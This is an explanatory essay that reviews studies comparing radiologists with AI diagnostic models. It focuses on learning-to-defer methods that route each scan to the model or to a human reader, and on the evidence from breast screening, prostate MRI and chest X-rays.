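Unlike specialized diagnostic models, chatbots that accept images were not trained for one narrow task. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans to four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models. Each had to name the single most specific diagnosis, with half a point for a partly correct answer. The radiologists scored 83% and the best model, GPT-5, scored 30%. On the 13 X-rays, the scores were 89% and 31%.

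That gap has shrunk quickly. In November 2025 the same laboratory reported a score of 57% for Google's next model, in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. It isn't clear that the model did surpass the trainees. Datta and colleagues put the trainees at 45% overall, but the trainees' scores on the three types of scan average 56%.

In 2026 the laboratory released a second version of its test, covering 200 cases and 16 models. The most accurate model nearly matched the radiologists' accuracy, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. But the test's main score takes confidence into account. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident mistake loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. On this measure the radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best model got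 758. Several models would have scored much better by declining to answer more often, and this overconfidence is a serious weakness for deferral.

The test probably favours the radiologists. In the first version, radiologists chose the cases, and they kept only those with one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could derive from the image. That leaves out the many scans on which a good radiologist would list several possibilities. The 2026 results also describe models that newer ones have already replaced.

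### Who decides what the right answer was?

All of these scores depend on the reference standard, which can favour either the radiologist or the model. Few findings on chest X-rays lead to a biopsy, for example, so comparisons often have to use the opinion of a panel of radiologists as the standard. Any reader who contradicts the panel is counted as wrong, so such a comparison can never show that a model is better than the panel.

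A panel can also make the test too easy. If researchers keep only the X-rays on which at least two of three experts accept every label, they get a cleaner standard but discard the disputed images, where the choice between a model and a radiologist matters most.

Biopsies are more objective, but doctors only take them when someone suspects cancer. In the three trials behind SCARLET-1, between 33% and 67% of the patients had neither a biopsy nor follow-up that could reveal a missed cancer, because their MRI had looked normal to the radiologists. If the model flagged a real tumour in one of these patients, there was no tissue to confirm it. Saha and colleagues therefore mainly tested whether the model agreed with the standard-of-care diagnosis as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would, rather than its accuracy. That diagnosis came from a tissue examination where there was one, and otherwise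 from at least two expert radiologists. This is a sensible response to missing data, but it means the 83% mentioned above partly measures agreement with radiologists.

In breast screening, the same bias can decide who wins. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 249,402 screenings in southern Denmark, with the model's threshold set to match the specificity of the first readers:

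| Cancers flagged | Model | First readers |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 1,156 | 1,252 |
| Interval cancers | 117 | 39 |
| Total | 1,273 | 1,291 |

The radiologists lead the model by 96 cancers when only those found at screening are counted. The lead shrinks to 18, out of more than 2,000 cancers, when the count also includes interval cancers, which the screening programme missed.

Long follow-up removes much of this bias but creates a smaller one in the other direction. The Google model flagged 25% of the interval cancers in the British study, but it marked the exact lesion in only 58% of those it flagged. For the others, a recall might have led to tests in the wrong place and false reassurance. Also, not every interval cancer is a reading mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues,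 2025), radiologists in Switzerland re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37.

The cleanest way to compare the two readers is to investigate whatever either one flags. MedImaging's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* describes a plan to do this for prostate MRI in the PARADIGM trial. A radiologist and an AI system would read each scan without seeing each other's result, and doctors would biopsy any lesion that either one reports. This design would treat the two readers equally, though it would not find cancers that both overlook.

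### Cases the model is unsure of

If a model's confidence is useful, the model should be less accurate on the cases it is unsure of. In a Dutch study of 41,469 screening exams, a mammography model had an AUC of 0.96 on the exams where it was certain and 0.87 on the rest, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The researchers simulated a system in which the model read the exams it was certain about and the usual two radiologists read the other 62%. This system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every exam.

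This shows that the model's certainty is informative, but not that radiologists read the uncertain exams well, because those exams may be hard for everyone. The Dutch model was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, whose tissue can also hide a tumour from a radiologist. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), a Singapore study, found that consultant radiologists had an AUC of 0.96 for women without dense breasts and 0.88 for women with them.

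The evidence from prostate MRI is more direct. *Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2026) simulated deferral on the 400 scans that 62 radiologists had read. The AI decided the 195 scans on which it was confident, with a sensitivity and specificity of 94.7%, and the radiologists' readings decided the other 205.

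| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists read all 400 scans | 89.4% | 57.7% |
| AI decides 195, radiologists the other 205 | 89.0% | 69.2% |

If the AI kept the same share of patients with cancer as without, these figures imply that the radiologists found roughly 84% of the cancers among the deferred scans and cleared roughly 45% of the healthy patients. Both rates are clearly worse than their rates on all 400 scans, so the scans that were hard for the AI were also hard for the radiologists.

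The AI may even have read the deferred scans better than the radiologists did. When it read all 400 scans alone, at a threshold that matched the radiologists' sensitivity, it produced about half as many false positives as they did, according to *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*. That puts its specificity at about 79%, ten points higher than with deferral. The two approaches should give nearly the same answers on scans where the AI was confident, so most of the difference must come from the deferred ones. The comparison favors the AI somewhat, because the researchers matched its threshold to the radiologists on the test scans, which a hospital could not do in advance. Still, the AI was right to be unsure about the deferred scans, but handing them over probably made the results worse.

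That result does not hold everywhere. In an experiment with 227 radiologists (described in a later section), the radiologists did better than the AI where the AI was uncertain. Whether radiologists do better in such cases seems to depend on the task and the model.

### When the two disagree

For a yes-or-no question such as "is there cancer?", deferral can make a difference only when the model and the radiologist disagree. The Singapore study by Goh and colleagues is unusually helpful because it reports these disagreements in detail. Seventeen radiologists, working without AI, read mammograms from 500 women, and the researchers compared each reading with that of a commercial model, FxMammo. They confirmed the cancers by biopsy. The other women either had a biopsy that found no cancer or went 24 months without a cancer diagnosis.

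| | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings where human and AI disagreed | 319 | 380 | 838 |
| AI right | 174 (55%) | 238 (63%) | 560 (67%) |
| Only the human called cancer | 83 | 83 | 155 |
| Human right | 66 (80%) | 60 (72%) | 97 (63%) |
| Only the AI called cancer | 236 | 297 | 683 |
| AI right | 157 (67%) | 215 (72%) | 502 (73%) |

The AI was right slightly more often than the consultants in these disagreements, but which reader called cancer matters more than the total. Cancer calls made only by the consultant were right 80% of the time, compared with 67% for those made only by the AI. Always siding with the AI would therefore have dismissed 66 correct cancer calls by consultants to avoid 17 false alarms.

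The pattern reverses for junior residents. When only the resident called cancer, the call was right 63% of the time, compared with 73% when only the AI did. The residents also got far more cancer readings wrong that the AI got right, 502 in all. Even so, they were right in 278 of the 838 disagreements, so their readings still contained information that the AI lacked.

The table and the consultants' sensitivity and specificity imply that the AI and the consultants were both wrong on about 181 of 2,000 readings. A system that always picked the correct reader when at least one was right would therefore have reached 91% accuracy, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for the consultants. The potential gain from choosing the right reader for each case is much larger than the difference in accuracy between the two.

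It would be a mistake to carry these percentages over to a screening programme, because half of the women in the study had cancer. In screening it is closer to 1 in 100. Take 10,000 women of whom 100 have cancer, and assume that the consultants and the AI make errors at the same rates as in Singapore:

| | Correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI calls cancer | 16 | 782 |
| Only the consultant calls cancer | 7 | 168 |

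Now the consultants are right in about 81% of the disagreements, although neither reader has changed. Nearly all the women are healthy, so a reader who says "no cancer" is nearly always right, and the consultants say it more often. But the cases that only the AI flags still contain more than twice as many cancers as the cases that only the consultants flag. Which reader is more reliable therefore depends on how many false alarms one is willing to accept to find another cancer.

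The calculation is only illustrative. The study set the AI's threshold with a formula that gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, but a screening programme would probably choose a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms. The study also excluded cancers biopsied more than three months after the mammogram, which removed most of the cancers that radiologists had originally missed. The consultants' 319 disagreements came from only 145 women, many of whose mammograms were read by several consultants, so the percentages are less certain than the number of readings suggests. The AI's overall lead over the consultants, an AUC of 0.93 against 0.90, was not statistically significant.

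### The case for trusting the radiologist anyway

There is still a reasonable argument for presuming that the radiologist is more reliable, at least on deferred cases. A model's accuracy may drop sharply on scanners, populations or types of patient that were rare in its training images. A radiologist who sees something unfamiliar can reason about it, look at earlier images, read the patient's notes or ask a colleague. Most laboratory comparisons remove these advantages. In the Singapore comparison, for instance, the readers had no earlier images or clinical history.

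There is fairly good evidence that earlier images help readers. The Google model uses only the four images of the current exam, while British readers can normally compare them with the last screening. On women's first screens, where no earlier images exist, the first readers recalled 11.8% of women and the model recalled 7.1%, and the model also flagged slightly more cancers. On later screens, the readers recalled about 4.5% and the model about 6.4%, calculated from the published totals. Women at later screens also differ in other ways, such as age, but the model read the same women and its recall rate changed little. Earlier images are the most likely explanation for most of the difference.

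Clinical context also seems to help radiologists, though the evidence is weaker. In the PI-CAI study, the AI outperformed the 62 radiologists who read scans for the experiment, but only matched the original readings by hospital radiologists, who had the patient's history and advice from colleagues. But those original readings influenced who had a biopsy, so the reference standard probably favoured them.

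Radiologists could lose both advantages if models are given the same information. The PI-CAI model already used the patient's age, prostate volume and level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker that can indicate cancer. A developer could also give a mammography model the previous exam. When a hospital compares a model with its radiologists, it should check what information each had, because there is much less reason to defer to a radiologist who receives the image without the notes or earlier scans.

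The argument that radiologists are better with unusual patients is weaker. Women who have had breast cancer before are a good test of it, because surgery and radiotherapy can change how the breast looks. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 Korean women who developed cancer in the other breast. Radiologists detected 243 of these cancers on the mammogram and the AI detected 271. The AI alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and both missed 145. This comparison included only women with cancer, so it didn't measure false alarms, and the breast with the new cancer was usually not the one that had been operated on. Still, the results don't suggest that radiologists are more reliable with such patients.

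*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports a less favourable result for AI in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The tool marked the right place in only 3 of 18 interval cancers. Radiologists had reported all 18 of these mammograms as negative, so the result shows that the AI would not have caught many of the cancers they missed, but it does not show that a radiologist would have done better.

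The presumption that the radiologist is more reliable has the most support when the model is used at a new hospital or with a new scanner. In the CT fracture studies, the models' sensitivity was 94% on scans from the institution or team that had developed them and 85% on scans from elsewhere. Commercial products had a sensitivity of 77%, compared with 83% for unaided humans, although these two figures again come mostly from different patients. The Google model recalled 6.3% of women screened on an older mammography scanner and 10.9% of those screened on a newer one from the same manufacturer.

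Kelly and colleagues then ran the model on new patients at two London services, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold using data from about eight years earlier. In about the first two weeks, the model would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the threshold, the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still above the readers' 4.7%.

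The main problem in London was the threshold. The model's AUC for each breast was 0.98, the same as on the older exams when the researchers scored both the same way, so it still ranked the images about as well as before, but its scores had shifted. A shift is easier to repair than a loss of ranking ability, but it is dangerous if the rejector uses fixed cut-offs. If scores drift upwards, the system causes many unnecessary recalls, which staff would notice within days. If they drift downwards, the system reports more cancers as normal with no radiologist looking, and the first sign may be an interval cancer a year later. When a hospital installs a new scanner, it therefore makes sense for radiologists to read every exam until the hospital has checked the model's scores on local images.

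## What if reliability depends on which radiologist reads, and when?

When a model defers a case, a particular radiologist reads it at a particular hour, but the comparisons so far have mostly treated radiologists as one reader with a fixed accuracy. A rejector trained on a department's pooled readings does the same. Radiologists differ enough in skill to change which cases a model should defer. Their accuracy may also change over the day, but the evidence for that is weaker and partly contradictory.

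### Some radiologists are better than others

Error rates alone don't show which radiologists are better, because some get harder cases. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) avoids this problem by using chest X-rays from US Veterans Health Administration emergency departments. An X-ray there usually goes to whoever is on call, so the choice of radiologist is close to random for a given place and time. The data cover 4.66 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists between 1999 and 2015.

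Chan and colleagues calculated each radiologist's diagnosis rate (the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia) and miss rate (the share who left without that diagnosis but received it within the next ten days). The diagnosis rate was 8.9% for a radiologist at the 10th percentile and 12.3% for one at the 90th. The miss rate was 0.2% at the 10th percentile and 1.8% at the 90th.

Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more, so some radiologists must be worse at telling which patients are ill. Different thresholds for diagnosis can't produce this pattern alone. If two radiologists ranked the same X-rays in the same order of suspicion, the one with the lower threshold would diagnose more patients and miss fewer.

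Chan and colleagues explain the pattern by estimating that radiologists treat a missed pneumonia as about 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. A radiologist who is less sure which patients are ill therefore does best to diagnose pneumonia in more patients. They measure skill as the correlation between the radiologist's impression and the patient's true condition, and estimate it at 0.76 for the 10th percentile of radiologists and 0.93 for the 90th. Differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

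These last figures depend on a statistical model's assumptions, but the link between diagnosing more and missing more does not. The emergency physician also takes part in the diagnosis, so the estimates describe each radiologist's effect on a joint decision.

Suppose a model reads a certain kind of X-ray correctly 80% of the time, radiologist A 88% and radiologist B 74%, and each radiologist is on duty half the time. The radiologists average 81%, so a rejector that doesn't know who is on duty defers all these X-rays, and the team gets 81% right. If it knew, it could defer only when A is on duty, and the team would get 84% right.

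### Does accuracy fall during the day?

The most striking figures come from Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations*, who analysed mammogram readings by 197 radiologists:

| Time of reading | Specificity |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 am | 82.74% |
| 10 am to noon | 71.70% |
| 2 to 4 pm | 81.39% |
| 4 to 6 pm | 73.95% |

A fall of 11 points within a morning could reverse a deferral decision. But the radiologists read test sets in a workshop, and a third of the cases were malignant, far more than in screening. An earlier version of the analysis, *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (2020), describes 197 reading assessments, which suggests one for each radiologist. If so, the table compares different people at different hours and doesn't follow anyone through a day. The analysis adjusted for experience and fellowship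 training, but the radiologists could have differed in other ways. Alshabibi and colleagues also found that time of day had no significant effect on sensitivity to lesions or on an overall measure of detection.

Another study, *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection*, had a different result. In it, 69 experienced breast radiologists read 50 mammograms at assigned hours between 7 am and 8 pm.

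Real screening is better evidence than a reading test, because missing a cancer has consequences. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 readers and more than a million women in England. The share of cancers that readers detected did not change over 200 mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th mammogram, mostly because there were fewer false alarms. In part of the data, the two readers of a batch worked through it in opposite orders and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so differences between the women can't explain the fall.

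Norwegian readers showed a similar drop in recalls, but with a small loss of sensitivity. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, analysed 2.9 million readings. Between the 10th and the 150th mammogram in a batch, estimated sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 85.9% and specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. Their study left out interval cancers, unlike the English study.

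In both countries, readers seem to become more reluctant to recall women as a session goes on. A rejector trained on plain accuracy would count this as an improvement even in Norway, where, per 1,000 readings, readers raised about 11 fewer false alarms and found 0.3 fewer cancers at the 150th mammogram than at the 10th.

Fatigue does seem to matter in some other settings. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022) describes a study of tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces hundreds of images per exam. The odds of recalling a woman rose 11.5% with every hour of the day among radiologists with five years' experience or less, but more experienced radiologists showed no such rise. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* reports that 32 trainee specialists reading abdominal and pelvic CT scans outside normal hours had error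 rates of 1.1% in the morning and 3.7% after midnight.

Whether errors rise or fall with fatigue depends on the type of image, the reader's experience and the kind of error. A hospital would have to measure the effect locally rather than rely on one fatigue curve from this literature.

### Choosing among several readers

When several radiologists are available, the optimal rule is to find the reader most likely to be right on the image and defer to that person if they are more likely to be right than the model. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) derives this rule. A network that can either give one of K diagnoses or defer to one of J readers has K + J possible actions.

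Applied case by case, the rule has an obvious flaw: if one radiologist is the best at everything, that person gets every deferred case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, therefore allocate a whole batch of cases at once. This invented example shows why that helps:

| Chance of a correct reading | Radiologist A | Radiologist B | Model |
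|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% | 70% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 60% | 70% |

Each radiologist has time for one case. If case 1 goes to its best reader, A, then the best remaining choice for case 2 is the model, and the expected number of correct readings is 1.65. Giving case 1 to B and case 2 to A raises it to 1.80, because accuracy falls a little on case 1 but rises much more on case 2.

This method applies each reader's workload limit only when it allocates cases, so a hospital could change the rota without retraining anything. Some earlier methods instead use a fixed penalty for deferring to each reader, which can't adjust to the rota. But because this method allocates cases in batches, each batch has to accumulate first, so it suits screening better than emergency work.

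Alves and colleagues also warn against training the classifier and rejector together. Joint training can help when data are scarce, but the classifier then tends to be worst at the cases that are usually deferred to a radiologist. If the radiologist who usually takes those cases is away, the model has to classify them itself.

Many multi-expert methods require every reader's answer on every training case, which almost no hospital has. Alves and colleagues' method needs only one reading per case. It trains a single model to predict, from the case and the reader's identity, whether that reader will be right. Predictions for readers with few cases benefit from what the model learns about the others. In a fraud detection test with nine synthetic analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, but its value in radiology is unknown.

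### Readers with few recorded readings

A hospital may have many X-rays with a known diagnosis but few that a particular radiologist has read. Alves and colleagues cite a semi-supervised method by Hemmer and colleagues (2023) that learns from the X-rays the radiologist has read and predicts how that person would have read the rest. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat the missing readings as unknowns and alternate between estimating them and refitting the deferral model. They build workload limits into the same procedure, according to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025).

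Predicting a radiologist's missing readings adds no new evidence about that radiologist. If a radiologist has read only three X-rays with a collapsed lung, a thousand predicted readings of collapsed lungs still depend on those three and on how well the other cases generalise.

A newly hired radiologist has no track record. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods for this situation. Both ask the new reader to label a small set of cases with known diagnoses. L2D-Pop, which is trained on many experts, adjusts the deferral rule directly to the reader's answers. EA-L2D uses the answers to estimate the reader's accuracy on each diagnosis. In the paper's experiments, neither method did much better than ordinary deferral on image sets with three or four classes, and EA-L2D did poorly on one with 100 classes.

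The small set limits what any such method can do. A radiologist who gets 18 of 20 cases right for one diagnosis has an estimated accuracy of 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. That range will often include the model's accuracy, in which case the test wouldn't show whether the radiologist or the model should read.

### Following a reader through the day

Zhang and colleagues designed FALCON for readers who tire. It decides whether to defer a case based on the image and the number of cases the reader has already received. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final diagnosis and a penalty that grows while the number of deferred cases is outside a set range. FALCON can therefore reserve the time when a reader performs best for the cases that most need it. It outperformed earlier deferral methods at every share of deferred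 cases.

But all its readers were simulated, and they tired very quickly. A simulated pathologist reading images of colon tissue started at 80% to 90% accuracy, improved to between 90% and 100%, and would have fallen to about 60% to 70% after about 100 readings. The English screening readers showed no loss of sensitivity over 200 mammograms, so a hospital that assumed the simulated decline would take cases away from people who were still reading well.

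Mou and colleagues avoid assuming any particular curve. They add time to the optimal rule:

defer at time t if P(radiologist correct at time t | x) ≥ the highest P(diagnosis | x)

Only the radiologist's accuracy changes during the day. Suppose the model's best answer has an 80% chance of being right. If the radiologist is right on 88% of similar images at 9 am and 76% at 5 pm, the system should defer in the morning but not in the afternoon. If the radiologist's accuracy falls only from 95% to 85%, it stays above the model's 80%, so the system should defer all day and doesn't need to track the time.

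Their rejector is a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one case to the next. For each X-ray, it works as follows:

1. An image network turns the X-ray into a list of numbers that describe its features.
2. The recurrent network combines these features with its memory of earlier cases and with whether the radiologist was right on the most recent deferred case.
3. It gives a score for deferring, and the system defers if that score is at least as high as the score of every diagnosis.
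4. If the system defers and somebody later checks the radiologist's answer, the result becomes an input for later cases. If the model keeps the case, the last known result stays in place.

For every training case, the network learns whether the expert was right. In use, it can learn this only for deferred cases, since the radiologist doesn't read the others. After several mistakes by the radiologist, the system may stop deferring, and then it has no data to show that the radiologist's accuracy has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a case now and then to check.

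They tested the method on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and compared it with an ordinary rejector that ignores the time of day. They also tested a simpler version that has a separate deferral output for each time slot and receives no feedback on the radiologist's answers. The scores are the AUC of the whole system, averaged over 14 findings:

| Rejector | General pattern of fatigue | Emergency department pattern |
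|---|---|---|
| Ignores time of day | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| Separate output for each time slot | 0.837 | 0.807 |
| Recurrent network | 0.836 | 0.806 |

Mou and colleagues simulated the radiologist in this experiment, using the pattern of fatigue from a study of 117,402 reports by residents, who are doctors training in radiology. That study measured how closely each preliminary report matched the final version reviewed by a senior colleague, which is only a rough guide to accuracy. Mou and colleagues stretched the pattern to fill the range of accuracies that three real radiologists had shown on CheXpert, from 69.5% to 88.5%. The drift in accuracy was still too small to change the deferral decision over the week, so they amplified it until the simulated accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%.

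They describe the result as a stress test, and it shows that the method can follow very large changes. But they had to amplify the drift, which suggests that the effect of ordinary fatigue may be too small to matter for deferral. The table also suggests that time alone can account for most of the improvement, because the version without feedback did just as well.

Their experiment with small photographs supports this. For the human labeller whose accuracy drifted most, the recurrent network outperformed ordinary deferral by 3.3 points when it received feedback and by 3.0 points when it didn't. Feedback mattered more when the labeller departed from the usual pattern. The gains were similar when the researchers used the labellers' real answers, but they had chosen these three labellers from 2,571 because their accuracy changed so much.

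### When deferral is worse for some patients

Radiologists' accuracy can also depend on the patient. Suppose a rejector defers 100 cases, and the model would have been right on 70% of them in either of two patient groups:

| Patient group | Deferred cases | Model right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 56 | 64 |
| B | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 76 |

Deferral prevents six errors overall but adds two in group B. Overall accuracy would hide this, especially if group B is small. A rejector that estimated the radiologist's accuracy for each group would leave group B's cases to the model, but it would need enough readings from that group to learn the difference, and a way to identify which cases belong to the group.

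Madras and colleagues proposed a training penalty that reduces differences between groups in their false positive and false negative rates. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026), this approach requires the system to know each patient's group when it is in use. Hospitals don't always have that information.

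Their own system, PecMan, needs group labels only during training. It first trains a shared image network with a loss that gives extra weight to difficult cases and to groups whose errors differ most from the average. It then trains a separate classifier for each group, defined for example by sex, age or race. For a new patient, a gating network uses the image to weight each classifier and the clinician, and a final network combines their predictions. PecMan can therefore rely on the models, the clinician or a combination of both, which goes beyond deferral in the strict sense.

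Zhang, Masroor and colleagues report that PecMan achieves better trade-offs between accuracy, equality across groups and clinicians' workload than methods that handle fairness or cooperation separately. A hospital using PecMan would still need group labels for at least some patients to check whether the system was fair.

### What a hospital would have to record

Most hospitals would need better records before they could use any of these methods:

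| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Who read the case and at what time | Estimating accuracy by reader and hour |
| The reader's answer before seeing the model's output or a colleague's opinion | Measuring that person's own accuracy |
| The model's answer on every case, including deferred ones | Comparing the two on the same cases |
| Biopsy, follow-up or independent review | Deciding who was right |
| Patient group | Checking whether deferral harms anyone |
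| The rota and the number of cases already read | Setting workload limits |

Hospitals could collect most of this automatically. Finding out who was right is harder, because treatment can hide the answer. As Chan and colleagues point out, once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they ever had pneumonia. Their data therefore can't identify unnecessary diagnoses, and can identify missed pneumonias only when the patient returns to the same health system.

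The correct diagnosis may also arrive too late to help account for a reader's tiredness on a particular afternoon. Mou and colleagues found that delaying feedback by up to ten images did little harm, but a missed pneumonia took up to ten days to appear in the veterans' data, and a missed breast cancer can take years.

In screening, there are also too few cancers to measure one radiologist's sensitivity precisely. About 1% of the women in the English study had a cancer that screening found or that appeared within three years. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about 50 such women. If the radiologist's true sensitivity is 80%, a year's data would estimate it to within about 11 percentage points. Splitting those 50 cancers by time of day would leave too few in each group for a useful comparison.

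In teaching hospitals, senior radiologists routinely check residents' reports, which provides one source of faster feedback. These checks measure agreement with a supervisor, who can also be wrong, but the results arrive soon enough for a rejector to use. For fully trained radiologists, a hospital could pay for independent second readings of a random sample of deferred cases.

Feedback might also help the radiologists. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, readers who obtained feedback had higher specificity, but the study had only 21 readers, and the more careful ones may have been those who sought feedback. However, Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for the deferral decision.

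## Has deferral beaten both the model and the radiologist on recorded readings?

Deferral has beaten both the model and the radiologist in several studies of breast screening and with some commercial tuberculosis software. The evidence is much weaker for chest X-rays with many possible findings, and the most impressive recent result there doesn't hold up well. All these studies are replays. Researchers take old cases that have a model's score, a clinician's recorded answer and the correct diagnosis, then apply a deferral rule and count the answer of whichever reader the rule picks. Replays are cheap and put no patient at risk, but they assume that clinicians would have given the same answers under deferral.

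### Automating both ends of the score range

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, replayed mammograms from the German screening programme. Their model reported exams below a low threshold as normal and flagged exams above a high one as suspicious. For everything in between, the replay used the radiologist's original decision. The results below come from two screening sites that had supplied no training images, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams:

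| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Single radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Model with deferral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The model alone did worse than the radiologist on both measures, but the combination did better than either alone. The combination also correctly cleared 63% of exams without a radiologist.

The software has to clear normal exams and flag suspicious ones to improve both sensitivity and specificity. Software that only clears exams can't raise sensitivity, because it misses any cancer it clears and the radiologist's other readings stay the same. Software that only flags exams can't raise specificity. When the software does both, the cancers gained by flagging can outnumber those lost by clearing, and the false alarms avoided by clearing can outnumber those added by flagging. The balance depends on the thresholds for clearing and flagging.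 With another pair of thresholds, sensitivity rose to 91.8%, but specificity fell to 92.6% and the share of exams cleared fell to 44.5%.

Leibig and colleagues compared deferral with one radiologist, although German screening uses two. Screening had found every cancer in the data, so the 87.2% is the share of cancers found by the pair that each reader noticed on average. The other reader had already caught the extra cancers that the model caught. The study left out interval cancers, so it can't show whether deferral finds cancers that both readers miss. Vara, which developed the model, funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

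### How CoDoC sets its deferral regions

Leibig and colleagues chose their thresholds by testing pairs on a validation set. With few cancers to learn from, many pairs do equally well on such a set, and some of them will do badly on new patients. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, is designed to avoid this problem. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a small program added to a finished diagnostic model. It uses only the model's score, not the image, and learns its deferral rule from past cases that a clinician has also read.

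CoDoC calculates, for each score, whether deferring would do more good than harm. Suppose the model classifies any score above 0.5 as cancer, and consider the women who score around 0.4. The model would clear them all, so deferring changes the result only for those the clinician would recall. If this group contains 4% of all the cancers and the clinician recalls half of those, deferring raises sensitivity by 2 points. If it also contains 10% of the healthy women and the clinician recalls one in twenty of them, deferring lowers specificity by half a point. If CoDoC weights the two measures equally, it would defer these women to the clinician.

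Above a score of 0.5 the model would recall everyone, so the calculation is reversed. Deferring gains specificity when the clinician clears a healthy woman and loses sensitivity when the clinician clears a woman with cancer. The hospital chooses how much weight each measure gets. CoDoC smooths the counts across neighbouring scores, so that the result doesn't depend on a handful of cancers, and defers wherever the weighted gain exceeds the weighted loss. On large datasets this gave nearly the same results as searching for thresholds, and it did better when there were fewer than about 1,000 cases to learn from.

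### What CoDoC gained

The table shows sensitivity and then specificity, with CoDoC tuned to reduce false alarms:

| Mammograms | Clinicians | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, deferring to the first reader | 62.7% / 92.8% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 64.4% / 96.5% |
| UK, deferring to double reading | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US community screening centre | 50.0% / 88.0% | 48.3% / 86.3% | 50.0% / 91.2% |
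| NYU Langone Health, with a different model | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |

The UK test covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. The second row is the most important because double reading is the standard of care in the UK. CoDoC matched the sensitivity of double reading, produced fewer false positives and cut the number of human reads per exam from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues put the reduction in false positives at 25%, but the specificities in the table give about 21%.

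In the study, CoDoC with a single reader used only 15% of one reader's workload, but it found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers than double reading did (a sensitivity of 64.4%, compared with 67.6%). The study counted the two sensitivities as equivalent because it allowed a margin of 5 percentage points. Its claim that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading is therefore overstated.

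The same margin also makes the version tuned for sensitivity look better than it is. In that version, deferring to the first reader raised the share of cancers found from 64.9% for the model alone to 72.6%, but lowered specificity from 93.9% to 91.8%. Per 1,000 women, that is about 1.2 more cancers found and 21 more false alarms. Some programmes would accept that trade-off.

The NYU result looks the best but is the least certain, because the test set had only about 30 exams with cancer. One more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by about 3 points. The gain in specificity is more certain because it was measured on thousands of healthy women. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) also reports a lung cancer test on CT scans, where deferral cut false positives by 11% and clinicians' reading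 workload by 93% with no loss of sensitivity.

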